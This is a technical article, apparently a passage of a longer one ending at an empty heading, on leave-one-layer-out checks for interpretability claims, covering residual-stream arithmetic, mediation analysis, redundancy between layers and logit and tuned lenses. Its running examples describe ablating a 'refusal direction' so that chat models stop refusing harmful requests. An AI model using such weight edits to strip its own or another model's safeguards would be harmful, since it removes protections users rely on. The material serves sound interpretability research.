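# Leave-one-layer-out robustness checks for mechanistic claims about language models

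## Layers, mediators and the leave-one-layer-out check

A leave-one-layer-out check tests the robustness of claims about what happens inside a language model. These models pass text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) often claim that some variable inside the stack produces some behaviour. To run the check, an analyst repeats the analysis behind such a claim once for each layer, leaving that layer out, and sees whether the conclusion changes. The check is not an established standard, and few studies run it under this name. More studies run something similar or publish layer-by-layer data that happen to bear on the question.

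Suppose researchers report that a feature in a 32-layer chat model mediates refusal, because removing it throughout the model cuts refusals of harmful requests by 60 percentage points. A reader repeats the analysis 32 times, leaving out a different layer each time. Leaving out any one of layers 1 to 31 barely changes the result, but without layer 32 the drop shrinks to 2 points. The original figure was correct, but it now supports a much smaller claim. The model computes its next-word scores from the output of layer 32 using only a rescaling and one fixed matrix, so a feature that separates refusal from compliance at that point may encode little more than the choice to output the word "Sorry". Removing it would stop refusals in roughly the same way as banning that word. The researchers presumably meant that the model represents the request as harmful and that this representation causes the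 refusal. To support that claim, the effect should persist when layer 32 is left out.

### The residual stream

For every token (a word or word piece) the model keeps a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It starts out as the token's embedding, $h_0$, and each layer adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After $L$ layers it is

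$$h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_L,$$

where $f_l$ is what layer $l$ adds. Each $f_l$ has two parts: the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. A final normalisation then rescales $h_L$, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary:

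$$\text{logits} = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_L).$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Layer 10's contribution may therefore still be present at layer 30, and measurements at neighbouring layers overlap a great deal.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that a model is not linear in its layers, even though the final vector can be written as a sum. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$, the final vector is not the old one plus $v$, because every later layer receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly. The sum is exact for a completed run, but it doesn't guarantee what an intervention will do, or that lenses, the methods that translate intermediate vectors into vocabulary scores, will be accurate. The path to the output becomes simple only at the last layer,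 so that layer needs separate treatment.

In practice, "layer $l$" does not always refer to the same vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, index the stream at the start of each layer. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses the stream just after each layer, before any final normalisation. On models with the GPT-NeoX architecture, the standard software option for returning hidden states gives a list whose last entry has already been through the final normalisation. A researcher who measures that entry and then intervenes on the output of the last layer is comparing two different quantities, and will get no error message. Jiang found that one such comparison, at the last layer of a 12-layer Pythia model, could not be fixed by rewording. Researchers who drop "the final layer" should therefore say which vector they dropped.

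### Directions and interventions

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a direction as a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, with the same weights for every input. Projecting an activation onto the direction gives a number measuring how strongly the activation points that way. A feature is a direction that seems to stand for one recognisable concept. Many published features come from sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into a large set of learned directions, with few active at a time.

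One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off the activations at one layer. Jiang's probes are logistic regressions, and a probe's weights define a direction. The difference-in-means method needs no training. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

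$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

A probe or a difference in means can show that information is present in a layer. Whether the model uses it is another matter, and to find out researchers intervene. In directional ablation they remove the part of an activation $x$ that lies along a unit vector $\hat r$ and leave the rest alone:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Steering instead adds a chosen vector, $x' = x + r$, usually at a chosen strength. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into a run on a different prompt and records how the output changes.

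A single study can apply these interventions to very different sets of layers. Arditi and colleagues take their refusal direction from one layer, add it at that layer only, and ablate it at every layer. So the "layer" of a mechanistic claim may be where researchers found a direction, where they added it, or everywhere they removed it. A leave-one-layer-out check gives a different result for each.

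### Mediators and their effects

A mediator is an internal variable through which a change in the input affects the output. The idea comes from causal inference. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin mediates part of the drug's effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Mueller and colleagues credit that work with popularising the approach.

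Their case study was gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the change is the proportional increase in the ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1$, or about 92.6.

To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, the candidate mediator, we keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes in the "man" run. If the ratio rose to 0.70 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be $0.70/0.14 - 1 = 4$. To measure the direct effect, we change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. If the ratio were 12.0 (also invented), the direct effect would be about 85. In a linear system the two effects would add up to the total. Here they add up to about 89 rather than 92.6 because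 the neuron and the rest of the model interact.

Vig and colleagues found that the sum held approximately for the attention heads of GPT-2, although nothing guarantees it in a non-linear model. For tests that work through components one by one, it matters more whether the separate indirect effects add up to the effect of changing all the components together. For attention heads, their sum came within about 11% of the joint effect. The gap was far larger for neurons. In the small version of GPT-2, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once gave 112.3, so measuring components one at a time can miss nearly all of an effect that many of them produce jointly.

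The location of the effect also depended on the choice of mediator, so the bias could not be assigned to a single layer. Among attention heads, the effect was concentrated in the middle of the model, and the first six heads that a greedy search selected in the 12-layer version were all in layers 4 and 5. Among neurons, it was strongest in the embedding and the first layer.

Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect more generally, for any metric $m$ and mediator $V$ on an input $x$:

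$$IE = m(V = v \mid x) - m(do(V = v') \mid x).$$

Here $v$ is the mediator's natural value, $v'$ is the value the experimenter imposes, and "do" marks the intervention. The term for the natural value comes first in the subtraction, the reverse of the order in Vig and colleagues' ratio, so a reported sign change means little unless the convention is stated. The imposed value can come from another prompt, a constant such as zero, or added noise, and the choice affects which components appear important.

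The survey also explains that a whole layer makes a poor mediator because everything the model computes has to pass through it. If a researcher replaces a layer's entire output with the output from another prompt, the model behaves exactly as if it had received the other prompt. By that test, every layer mediates every behaviour. A mediation claim is therefore informative only when it concerns part of a layer, such as a direction. The leave-one-layer-out check tests how far that claim depends on the part's behaviour at one particular depth.

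### Three operations under one name

Researchers may mean any of three operations when they say that they left a layer out.

The mildest way to leave out a layer is to exclude it from a pooled measurement. The model runs as before, and only the analyst's summary changes. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check in *The Attribution Blind Spot* and called it leave-one-layer-out ablation. They compared a model's activations with and without a retrieved document in the prompt, took one number from each of 9 to 22 layers, and trained a classifier on those numbers to tell whether the document had been in the model's training data. They scored the classifier by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Removing any single layer lowered the AUC by less than 0.007, and they concluded that the layers carry redundant information.

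Excluding a fixed set of layers is a related but weaker check than leaving out each layer in turn. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) omits the last two layers from an attention heatmap, on the grounds that attention there reflects the forming of the output. The omission is informative because the paper also states that its main finding is still visible when those layers are included.

In the next operation, researchers leave one layer out of the intervention. If a study ablates a direction at all 32 layers, the check ablates it at 31 and leaves the remaining layer untouched, repeating this for each layer. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) applies the same logic to individual attention and MLP components, dropping each in turn from a steering intervention that bypasses refusal and measuring how much less often the intervention succeeds. *Tree-Ising*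 (2026), on repairing models that get stuck in loops, always excludes the final layer because its MLP writes directly into the unembedding. From the other layers, it selects the two whose MLPs contribute most along a direction associated with looping. The exclusion made a difference on the smaller of two Qwen models, where the final layer was one of only three that stood out and the other two, layers 15 and 19, were selected.

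The most drastic operation is to switch off the layer itself. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by replacing a layer's output with its input, which amounts to setting $f_l = 0$, so every later layer works from an altered stream. It then measures how much the contributions of those later layers change. A large effect means the model needed the layer for something, perhaps for producing coherent text at all. It does not show that a claim about refusal, for example, depended on evidence from that layer.

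These operations can differ widely even within one study. Yu and colleagues also injected noise into single layers, which is closer to switching a layer off than to excluding it from a summary. Noise at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct cut the AUC by 0.300. That noise changes the readings from every later layer, whereas dropping a layer from the pool leaves the other layers' readings unchanged.

All three differ from a layer sweep, in which researchers make the same measurement or intervention at each layer separately. Researchers use a sweep to find what layer $l$ does alone, and a leave-one-layer-out check to find what the other layers do without it. In a typical sweep, from *Negative Before Positive* (2026), the experimenters run a model on a clean prompt and store the residual stream at every layer. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, patch in the stored stream at one layer, record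 the change in the output, and repeat for the next layer. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) likewise ablates a direction at one layer per run, and contrasts this with ablating it everywhere.

Neither result can replace the other. If ten layers carry the same information, a sweep may show ten strong effects while the leave-one-out differences are all near zero. If an effect needs several layers acting together, the sweep may show almost nothing, while leaving out any one of those layers may weaken the effect. Sweeps also tend to favour late layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that a late ablation leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild what was removed. In a test of whether this explained the apparent advantage of the paper's later intervention sites, most of that advantage disappeared, and the later sites won only 263 of 493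 comparisons.

### The influence of a layer

Let $\hat\theta$ be the number on which a claim rests, such as an indirect effect, a drop in refusals or a classifier's AUC, and let $\hat\theta_{(-l)}$ be the same number with layer $l$ left out. The influence of layer $l$ is

$$\Delta_l = \hat\theta - \hat\theta_{(-l)}.$$

An analyst reports $\Delta_l$ for every layer, along with the largest absolute value and any layer whose omission changes the sign of the estimate. In the imagined refusal study, $\Delta_{32}$ is $60 - 2 = 58$ points, and the other 31 values are close to zero. If the estimate without layer 32 were $-5$ instead, ablating the feature in the remaining layers would make refusals more common, so the claimed effect would be reversed as well as smaller. The analyst also has to rerun any step that used layer $l$, such as fitting a classifier or choosing the best layer, because otherwise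 the omitted layer still affects the result.

The statistic comes from leave-one-out methods such as the jackknife, which Maurice Quenouille developed from 1949 and which recomputes an estimate with each observation omitted in turn. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, extended the idea to small groups of observations. They found that removing just one of the 16,500 observations in a Mexican study changed the sign of the estimated effect of microcredit on household profit. Layers, however, come in a fixed order and each one feeds the next. They are not a sample, so the spread of the $\Delta_l$ is not a standard error.

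Broderick and colleagues recommend treating a result that depends on a few observations as less general, rather than discarding it. Similarly, a large $\Delta_l$ at the final layer is not in itself a reason to discard a claim, since some mechanisms do operate there. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a trigger that makes a model switch to French, and attributes about 62% of the causal effect to the last layer's MLP, three times as much as to any other component. A check that singled out this layer would correctly locate most of the effect. It would count against a claim that the switch happens in the middle of the model, but the paper describes the last layer as a readout stage that converts a signal from earlier layers into higher scores for French words.

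## What the arithmetic of the residual stream predicts

An analyst can predict much of what a leave-one-layer-out check will show before running any model, because the residual stream is a running sum with a simple readout at the end. The worked examples use invented numbers and assume that each layer adds the same amount regardless of what earlier layers do. Real layers respond to changes in their input, so some of the predictions need correcting.

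### Content that a later erasure removes

In a hypothetical four-layer model, the layers add 1, 2, 4 and 1 units to the stream along a direction $\hat r$, so the final vector has 8 units along it. If a researcher erases the direction after every layer, the final vector has none.

If the researcher skips the erasure after layer 3, the stream leaves that layer with 4 units, layer 4 adds 1, and the next erasure removes all 5, so the final vector still has none. Skipping the erasure after layer 1 or layer 2 also leaves none, because the later erasures remove everything. Only skipping the erasure after layer 4 leaves anything in the final vector, namely the 1 unit that layer 4 wrote. Layer 4 is therefore the only layer with any influence, even though it wrote an eighth of the total and layer 3, which has an influence of zero, wrote half.

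This result depends on how the researcher carries out the ablation. Arditi and colleagues show that erasing a direction from the stream is equivalent to editing the model's weights so that no component can write along it. Every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream becomes

$$W' = W - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W.$$

Their proof assumes that the researcher has also erased the direction after every earlier write. Leaving out one layer breaks that assumption, and the two methods then give different answers. If the weights of layer 3 stay unedited, its 4 units enter the stream and nothing later removes them.

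| Layer left out | Units it writes | Units left at the end, erasing from the stream | Units left at the end, editing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weight-editing version is clearly better for finding which layers write the direction. A researcher who reports only that "leaving out any layer but the last made no difference" should say which version they ran, because with erasure from the stream, the arithmetic predicts this result for almost any direction.

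The exception is that layer 4 runs before the next erasure, so it receives 4 units that the full ablation would have removed. If it responds by adding 3 units along another direction, such as one that favours the word "Sorry", erasing $\hat r$ afterwards leaves those 3 units mostly or entirely in place. Attention can also carry the surviving content to other token positions. So if skipping an early or middle layer changes the behaviour, this is fairly strong evidence that the following layer uses $\hat r$.

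The size of the gap matters too. Arditi and colleagues erase the direction twice in each layer, once at the start and once between the attention heads and the MLP. If a researcher skips only the first erasure, the surviving content reaches that layer's attention heads but not its MLP. If they skip both, it reaches the MLP too.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve the mathematical reasoning of two models, then tracked the change each vector caused in later layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change one layer later was still almost the same for every token. It became less uniform with depth, but some uniformity remained. The change was nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at the later layers, so erasing a later layer's own trained direction would have removed very little of it.

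### When each layer has its own direction

Many studies fit a separate direction at each layer instead of using one throughout. Let $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ be the unit directions for two neighbouring layers, with cosine $c$ between them. Erasing $\hat a$ from $\hat b$ leaves $\hat b - c\,\hat a$, and the part of this that still lies along $\hat b$ is

$$\hat b \cdot (\hat b - c\,\hat a) = 1 - c^2.$$

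If the cosine between $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ is 0.8, for example, the surviving share is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. In the four-layer model, suppose that layer 3 writes its 4 units along $\hat b$ and the erasure after layer 4 removes $\hat a$. If the researcher skips the erasure after layer 3, $4 \times 0.36 = 1.44$ units survive along $\hat b$, whereas none would survive if the two directions were the same. The surviving share is 75% at a cosine of 0.5, 19% at 0.9, and 2% at 0.99.

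A near-zero influence is therefore better evidence when the directions differ between layers, because erasing at neighbouring layers then masks less of a layer's effect. A large influence may mean that layer 3 does something important, or only that its fitted direction differs from those of neighbouring layers, perhaps because of noise in a small sample. Publishing the cosines between neighbouring layers' directions would let readers judge how much of the effect the formula accounts for.

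The near-orthogonal vectors that Sinii and colleagues found are the extreme case, where $c$ is about 0 and almost everything survives. To test whether the difference in direction mattered for behaviour, they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that were constrained to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither performed as well. Their vectors come from reinforcement learning, though, and directions obtained by subtracting averages may well rotate more slowly from layer to layer.

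### The last layer and the words it favours

After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. Most recent models use a normalisation that divides the vector $h$ by its root-mean-square size, $s(h)$, and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain. With the gains absorbed into $w_t$, the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, adding a vector $v$ changes the token's logit from

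$$\frac{w_t \cdot h}{s(h)} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{w_t \cdot h + w_t \cdot v}{s(h+v)}.$$

If $v$ is small compared with $h$, the denominator hardly changes, and the logit shifts by about $w_t \cdot v / s(h)$. No later layer processes $v$. The logarithms of the model's word probabilities are therefore linear in the last layer, up to a constant, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* notes.

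Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "Sorry" with the row $(1, 0)$ and "Sure" with the row $(0, 1)$. If we ignore the normalisation, a final vector of $(3, 1)$ gives "Sorry" a probability of 88%. Ablating the direction $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 1)$, and the probability falls to 27%. The first entry might have reached 3 because the model detected a dangerous request, or because the user asked for a letter of apology. Ablating a direction built from refusal words changes the probability of those words whatever the model computed earlier, so the drop does not show which of the two occurred.

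Sinii and colleagues found an effect of this kind. Their last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the base Qwen model and a fully trained one, mainly by raising the probability of starting the answer with "To", the token it aligned with best. Appending "To" to each prompt without using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so the size of that gain doesn't show that the last layer does much of the reasoning. In Llama3.1-8B-It the favoured word was "Step" and the gain was smaller. Late layers can also affect the form of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that ablating a component at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-IT turned "I cannot" into third-person warnings.

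It is less clear how many layers this problem affects. A vector added one layer earlier persists to the end of the stream, so it still affects the logits directly, as well as through the last layer. Sinii and colleagues separated these two effects for their penultimate-layer vector by inserting it after the final block instead of before it. The gain shrank to about that of the last-layer vector. The rest had come from the final block, mostly from its MLP. Leaving out only the last layer would not have excluded the direct effect.

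Arditi and colleagues set an earlier cutoff and rejected any candidate direction from the last fifth of the layers. They wanted a higher-level feature, and they reasoned that just stopping the model from writing towards tokens such as "I" or "As" could disable refusal. They needed some such rule because they ranked candidates partly by the probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal, and removing a direction that writes towards those tokens would also lower that probability. The direction they chose for the 80-layer Qwen 72B came from layer 62, just inside the limit. However, the rule restricts only where a direction comes from, and they still ablated the direction in the last layer.

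### Averages across layers and growing norms

A study that pools one score per layer can have the same problem without any intervention. Suppose that nine layers score 0.02 and the tenth and last scores 0.80 (again invented). The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.02 + 0.80}{10} = 0.098.$$

The average score across all layers is 0.098. Dropping the last layer lowers it to 0.02, while dropping any other single layer raises it slightly, to 0.107. The full average is almost five times the score of a typical layer and about an eighth of the last layer's score, so it does not describe either.

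Differences in scale can produce these ten scores even if the model represents the property equally well at every layer. If the score is the projection of the stream vector onto a unit direction, it equals the vector's norm (length) times the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.02 at every layer, and the norm is 1 at the first nine layers and 40 at the last, the scores are again 0.02 at the first nine layers and 0.80 at the last.

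Residual stream norms tend to grow with depth because each layer adds its output to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if $L$ layers each write an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared norm of the sum is $L$, because the cross terms average out. The norm is then about $\sqrt{L}$, or 9 after 81 layers. If the writes all point the same way, the norm grows linearly and reaches 81. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth can be close to linear early in training, when layer outputs roughly align with the original embedding.

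A layer that writes one unit into a stream of norm 9 changes it by only about a ninth. To have as much influence as an early layer, a late one has to write more, even though normalisation gives it an input of fixed size. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) describes late layers producing disproportionately large outputs for this reason. However, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that most training runs penalise large weights, which discourages late layers from compensating fully.

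In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that the norm of the residual stream grew quickly and the layers' outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the size of each layer's contribution was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also reports that MLP outputs grew towards the final layers in all 16 models tested. Both results make it plausible that the last few layers would dominate a raw average.

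Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each layer's output and the existing stream. A negative cosine suggests that the layer is erasing features, and a positive one that it is strengthening them. The cosine was positive at first, then tended to be negative for most of the first half of the model and positive in the second half. The four-layer example, where every write is positive, therefore resembles the second half more closely.

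The amount of growth varies between models, so raw scores from different models are not directly comparable. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found higher variance at the last layer in deeper models of the same width. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several architectures at 1.3 billion parameters. Its own design ended with 4 times the variance of the standard one and 14 times that of a design meant to suppress growth. Variance is roughly proportional to the square of the norm, so the norm in its design was about 2 times that of the standard design and 3.7 times that of the growth-suppressing one.

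Leaving out one layer at a time will not reveal the disproportionate weight that gradual norm growth gives to late layers as a group. Suppose the norm grows by 5% per layer over 48 layers, with the cosine constant. The last layer supplies only 5% of the pooled total, so omitting it changes little, and omitting any other layer changes even less. But the last twelve layers together supply 49%. Omitting a block of late layers would expose this, as would dividing each score by the norm at its layer, which makes all the layers equal in this example. Dividing by the norm would not correct for a last-layer direction that mostly encodes the next word, because that problem comes from the vector's direction rather than its length.

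### Layers that can replace each other

Suppose two layers, A and B, each send a signal that is enough by itself to produce a refusal. Switching off only one of them changes nothing, but switching off both removes the refusal. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this to a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle by itself, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

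Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat this as one of three ways in which components can combine. In an OR gate either component suffices, in an AND gate the effect needs both, and in an ADDER gate their contributions add up. With an invented effect of size 1, the three behave as follows:

| Gate | Both on | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
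| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

They prove that removing components from a normal run can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. Restoring components in a corrupted run can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

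A leave-one-layer-out check can either remove a signal from a normal run or restore one in an ablated run, depending on what the analyst leaves out. Switching off one layer, or ablating the signal at one layer at a time in a sweep, is a removal test. It can miss an OR gate, where either of two layers, A or B, is enough to produce a refusal. If a study instead ablates the signal at every layer, leaving one layer out of the ablation restores that layer's signal while the others remain ablated. With an OR gate, the refusal then returns in full when A is left out, so A appears decisive. With an AND gate, where the refusal needs both layers, restoring either one alone has no effect, so both appear irrelevant. In either case, erasing the same direction at a later layer may remove the restored signal before it has any effect.

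It is uncertain how often true redundancy occurs. Mueller thinks that the effects of similar components usually add up, so that each makes a measurable difference. He wrote in 2024 that no one had yet shown simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. There was already evidence of a related pattern, in which a backup component becomes active only when the main one fails. Such a backup does nothing in a normal run, so leaving it out has no effect. Researchers have measured this self-repair in several models.

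Testing every combination of layers is impractical, since a 32-layer model has more than four billion subsets of layers. But it has only 496 pairs, 31 of them adjacent. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, and tests that inject a signal where it is absent as well as tests that remove it where it is present.

### Models that replace the plain sum

Some recent large models no longer use a single running sum. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the two models of that series keep several parallel streams $X_l$ per token and update them by

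$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $F_l$ is the layer, $A_l$ and $C_l$ set how it reads from and writes to the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. The entries of $B_l$ are non-negative, and every row and column adds up to 1. Mixing can therefore move content between streams, but it preserves the total along any direction. The argument about persistence still holds if the researcher erases the direction from all the streams. If they erase it from only one, the mixing can bring it back from the others.

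Attention Residuals change these predictions more. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes this design, in which a layer's input is a learned weighted combination of earlier outputs. Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks and draws on at most 9 sources at each step. Erasing a direction from the current input leaves it in the stored outputs, so a later layer may retrieve it.

Leaving out a source also changes the weights of the others. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) masks groups of sources in such a model and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. For example, if three sources have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The result reflects both the loss of one source and the strengthening of the other two, so an analyst cannot compare it directly with the influence of a layer in an ordinary model.

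### What a pass and a failure mean

Suppose a claim passes the check if its conclusion holds whichever single layer is omitted, and fails otherwise.

If a pooled measurement passes the check, no single layer's reading drives the summary. The layers' readings overlap, so a pass doesn't mean that several layers support the result independently. If the measurement fails, the summary depends on one layer's reading. When that is the last layer, the analyst should first rule out a difference in scale, then check whether the score tracks anything besides the next word.

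When an ablation erases one shared direction from the stream, most layers pass the leave-one-out check almost automatically. The last layer's result is usually the informative one. If the behaviour still changes when the last layer's contribution is left in place, the effect does not depend on blocking words at that point, although the layers just before it may still act on words directly. If the change disappears, the ablation may only have been blocking words, or the last layer may have rebuilt the signal from information that the earlier erasures did not touch. If the directions are the same throughout, a failure at an earlier layer suggests that later layers used what the skipped erasure left in the stream.

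Switching off a whole layer is a broader test. If the claim passes, the model can produce the behaviour without that layer, either because the layer was never involved or because others can replace it. If it fails, the cause may be only general damage to the model. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tested, so almost any claim about behaviour would fail there. To link a failure to refusal in particular, an analyst would have to show that switching off the same layer leaves unrelated abilities largely intact.

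## Reading words out of layers with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

A lens translates the residual-stream vector at an intermediate layer into scores over the vocabulary, so researchers can read a ranked list of words at every layer and token position. Many claims about what a model represents, and at what depth, start from these lists. Unlike an ablation, which changes a model's computation to measure the effects, a lens leaves the computation unchanged.

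Like a probe, a lens can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, applies this limit to all three lenses described here. A second problem is that lens readings converge by construction on the model's own output at the end of the stack, so they will match what the model writes there even if the lens is useless in earlier layers.

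### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the simplest version. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding early, to the vector at layer $l$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_l).$$

The last vector is $h_L = h_l + f_{l+1} + \dots + f_L$, so applying the lens at layer $l$ amounts to replacing the later layers' contributions with zero. At the last layer there are no later contributions, and the lens formula is the same as the model's own.

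Suppose the vocabulary again has two words, "Sorry" as $(1, 0)$ and "Sure" as $(0, 1)$, and ignore the normalisation. In a three-layer model, let the stream be $(1, 2)$ after layer 1, $(2, 1)$ after layer 2 and $(4, 1)$ after layer 3. The lens then gives "Sorry" a probability of 27%, 73% and 95% in turn. The 95% is the model's output, which would be the same even if the readings at layers 1 and 2 meant nothing, so it is not evidence that those readings are meaningful.

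On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that readings moved gradually towards the final prediction and often came close to it well before the end. For a passage that broke off at "an aut", an early reading would have completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on "autoregressive". In another example, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but at that position the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. GPT-2 must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, and the lens did show traces of it at its first occurrence. An analyst who read only the position where GPT-2 made the prediction, and left out the last few layers, would have found almost no sign of the word.

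The lens works only if the model represents words in roughly the same way at different depths. nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then produce nonsense. Ordinary training makes this less likely, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and because the penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. It could still happen, so a layer that the lens can't read may still contain information.

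Some models do defeat the lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the top word was often the input token itself, in more than half of the layers. They also measured bias. Averaged over a large sample of text, a fair reading should give each word about the same probability as the model's output does. If $p$ is the model's average distribution and $q_l$ the lens's average at layer $l$, the bias is

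$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)},$$

which is zero when the two match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For scale, the same measure between the final outputs of two Pythia models, one of them 75 times larger than the other, was 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, a word's steady rise across layers may only mean that the bias is wearing off.

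### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a correction. It first passes the vector through an affine map, which is a matrix $A_l$ followed by an added constant $b_l$, and then applies the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The constant $b_l$ makes up for the average contribution of later layers, which the logit lens wrongly treats as zero. The matrix $A_l$ corrects for changes in how the model represents information across layers. To fit them, the researchers freeze the model, start each $A_l$ as the identity matrix, run text through the model, and adjust $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one. The original training took 250 steps and less than an hour on one eight-GPU machine.

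The main tests in 2023 compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on bias and perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. Guessing evenly among 50 tokens scores 50, and perfect prediction scores 1. The tuned lens had much lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and lower perplexity on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

One of these tests comes close to a layer-exclusion check. To make the logit lens work on GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist had suggested feeding the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it:

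$$W_U \, \text{Norm}\big(h_l + f_L(h_l)\big),$$

where $f_L(h_l)$ is what the last layer adds when it receives $h_l$ directly. Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses on BLOOM 560M with the last layer kept in this way and with it dropped. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity in both cases, so its advantage did not depend on that choice. The test covers one fixed layer and concerns the quality of a lens, rather than any mechanism in BLOOM. For the other model families they used only one setting, keeping the last layer for GPT-Neo and dropping it for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, which makes comparisons between families less direct.

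Low perplexity is also weak validation, because researchers fit the tuned lens to the final output. For the same reason, discarding the last layer's reading does not remove that layer's influence. Training fits every $A_l$ and $b_l$ to approximate what all the later layers add, including the last one. To exclude the last layer strictly, an analyst would have to refit the lens, for example to the distribution decoded just before that layer.

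Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then erased each one from the model's activations by setting its value to the average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered greatly to the lens but little to the model. On Pythia 160M, they also tested whether an intervention pushed a lens's output and the model's output towards the same words. Agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens, and it improved with depth for both, as expected, since less computation separates a later layer from the output.

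### Do early layers guess common words?

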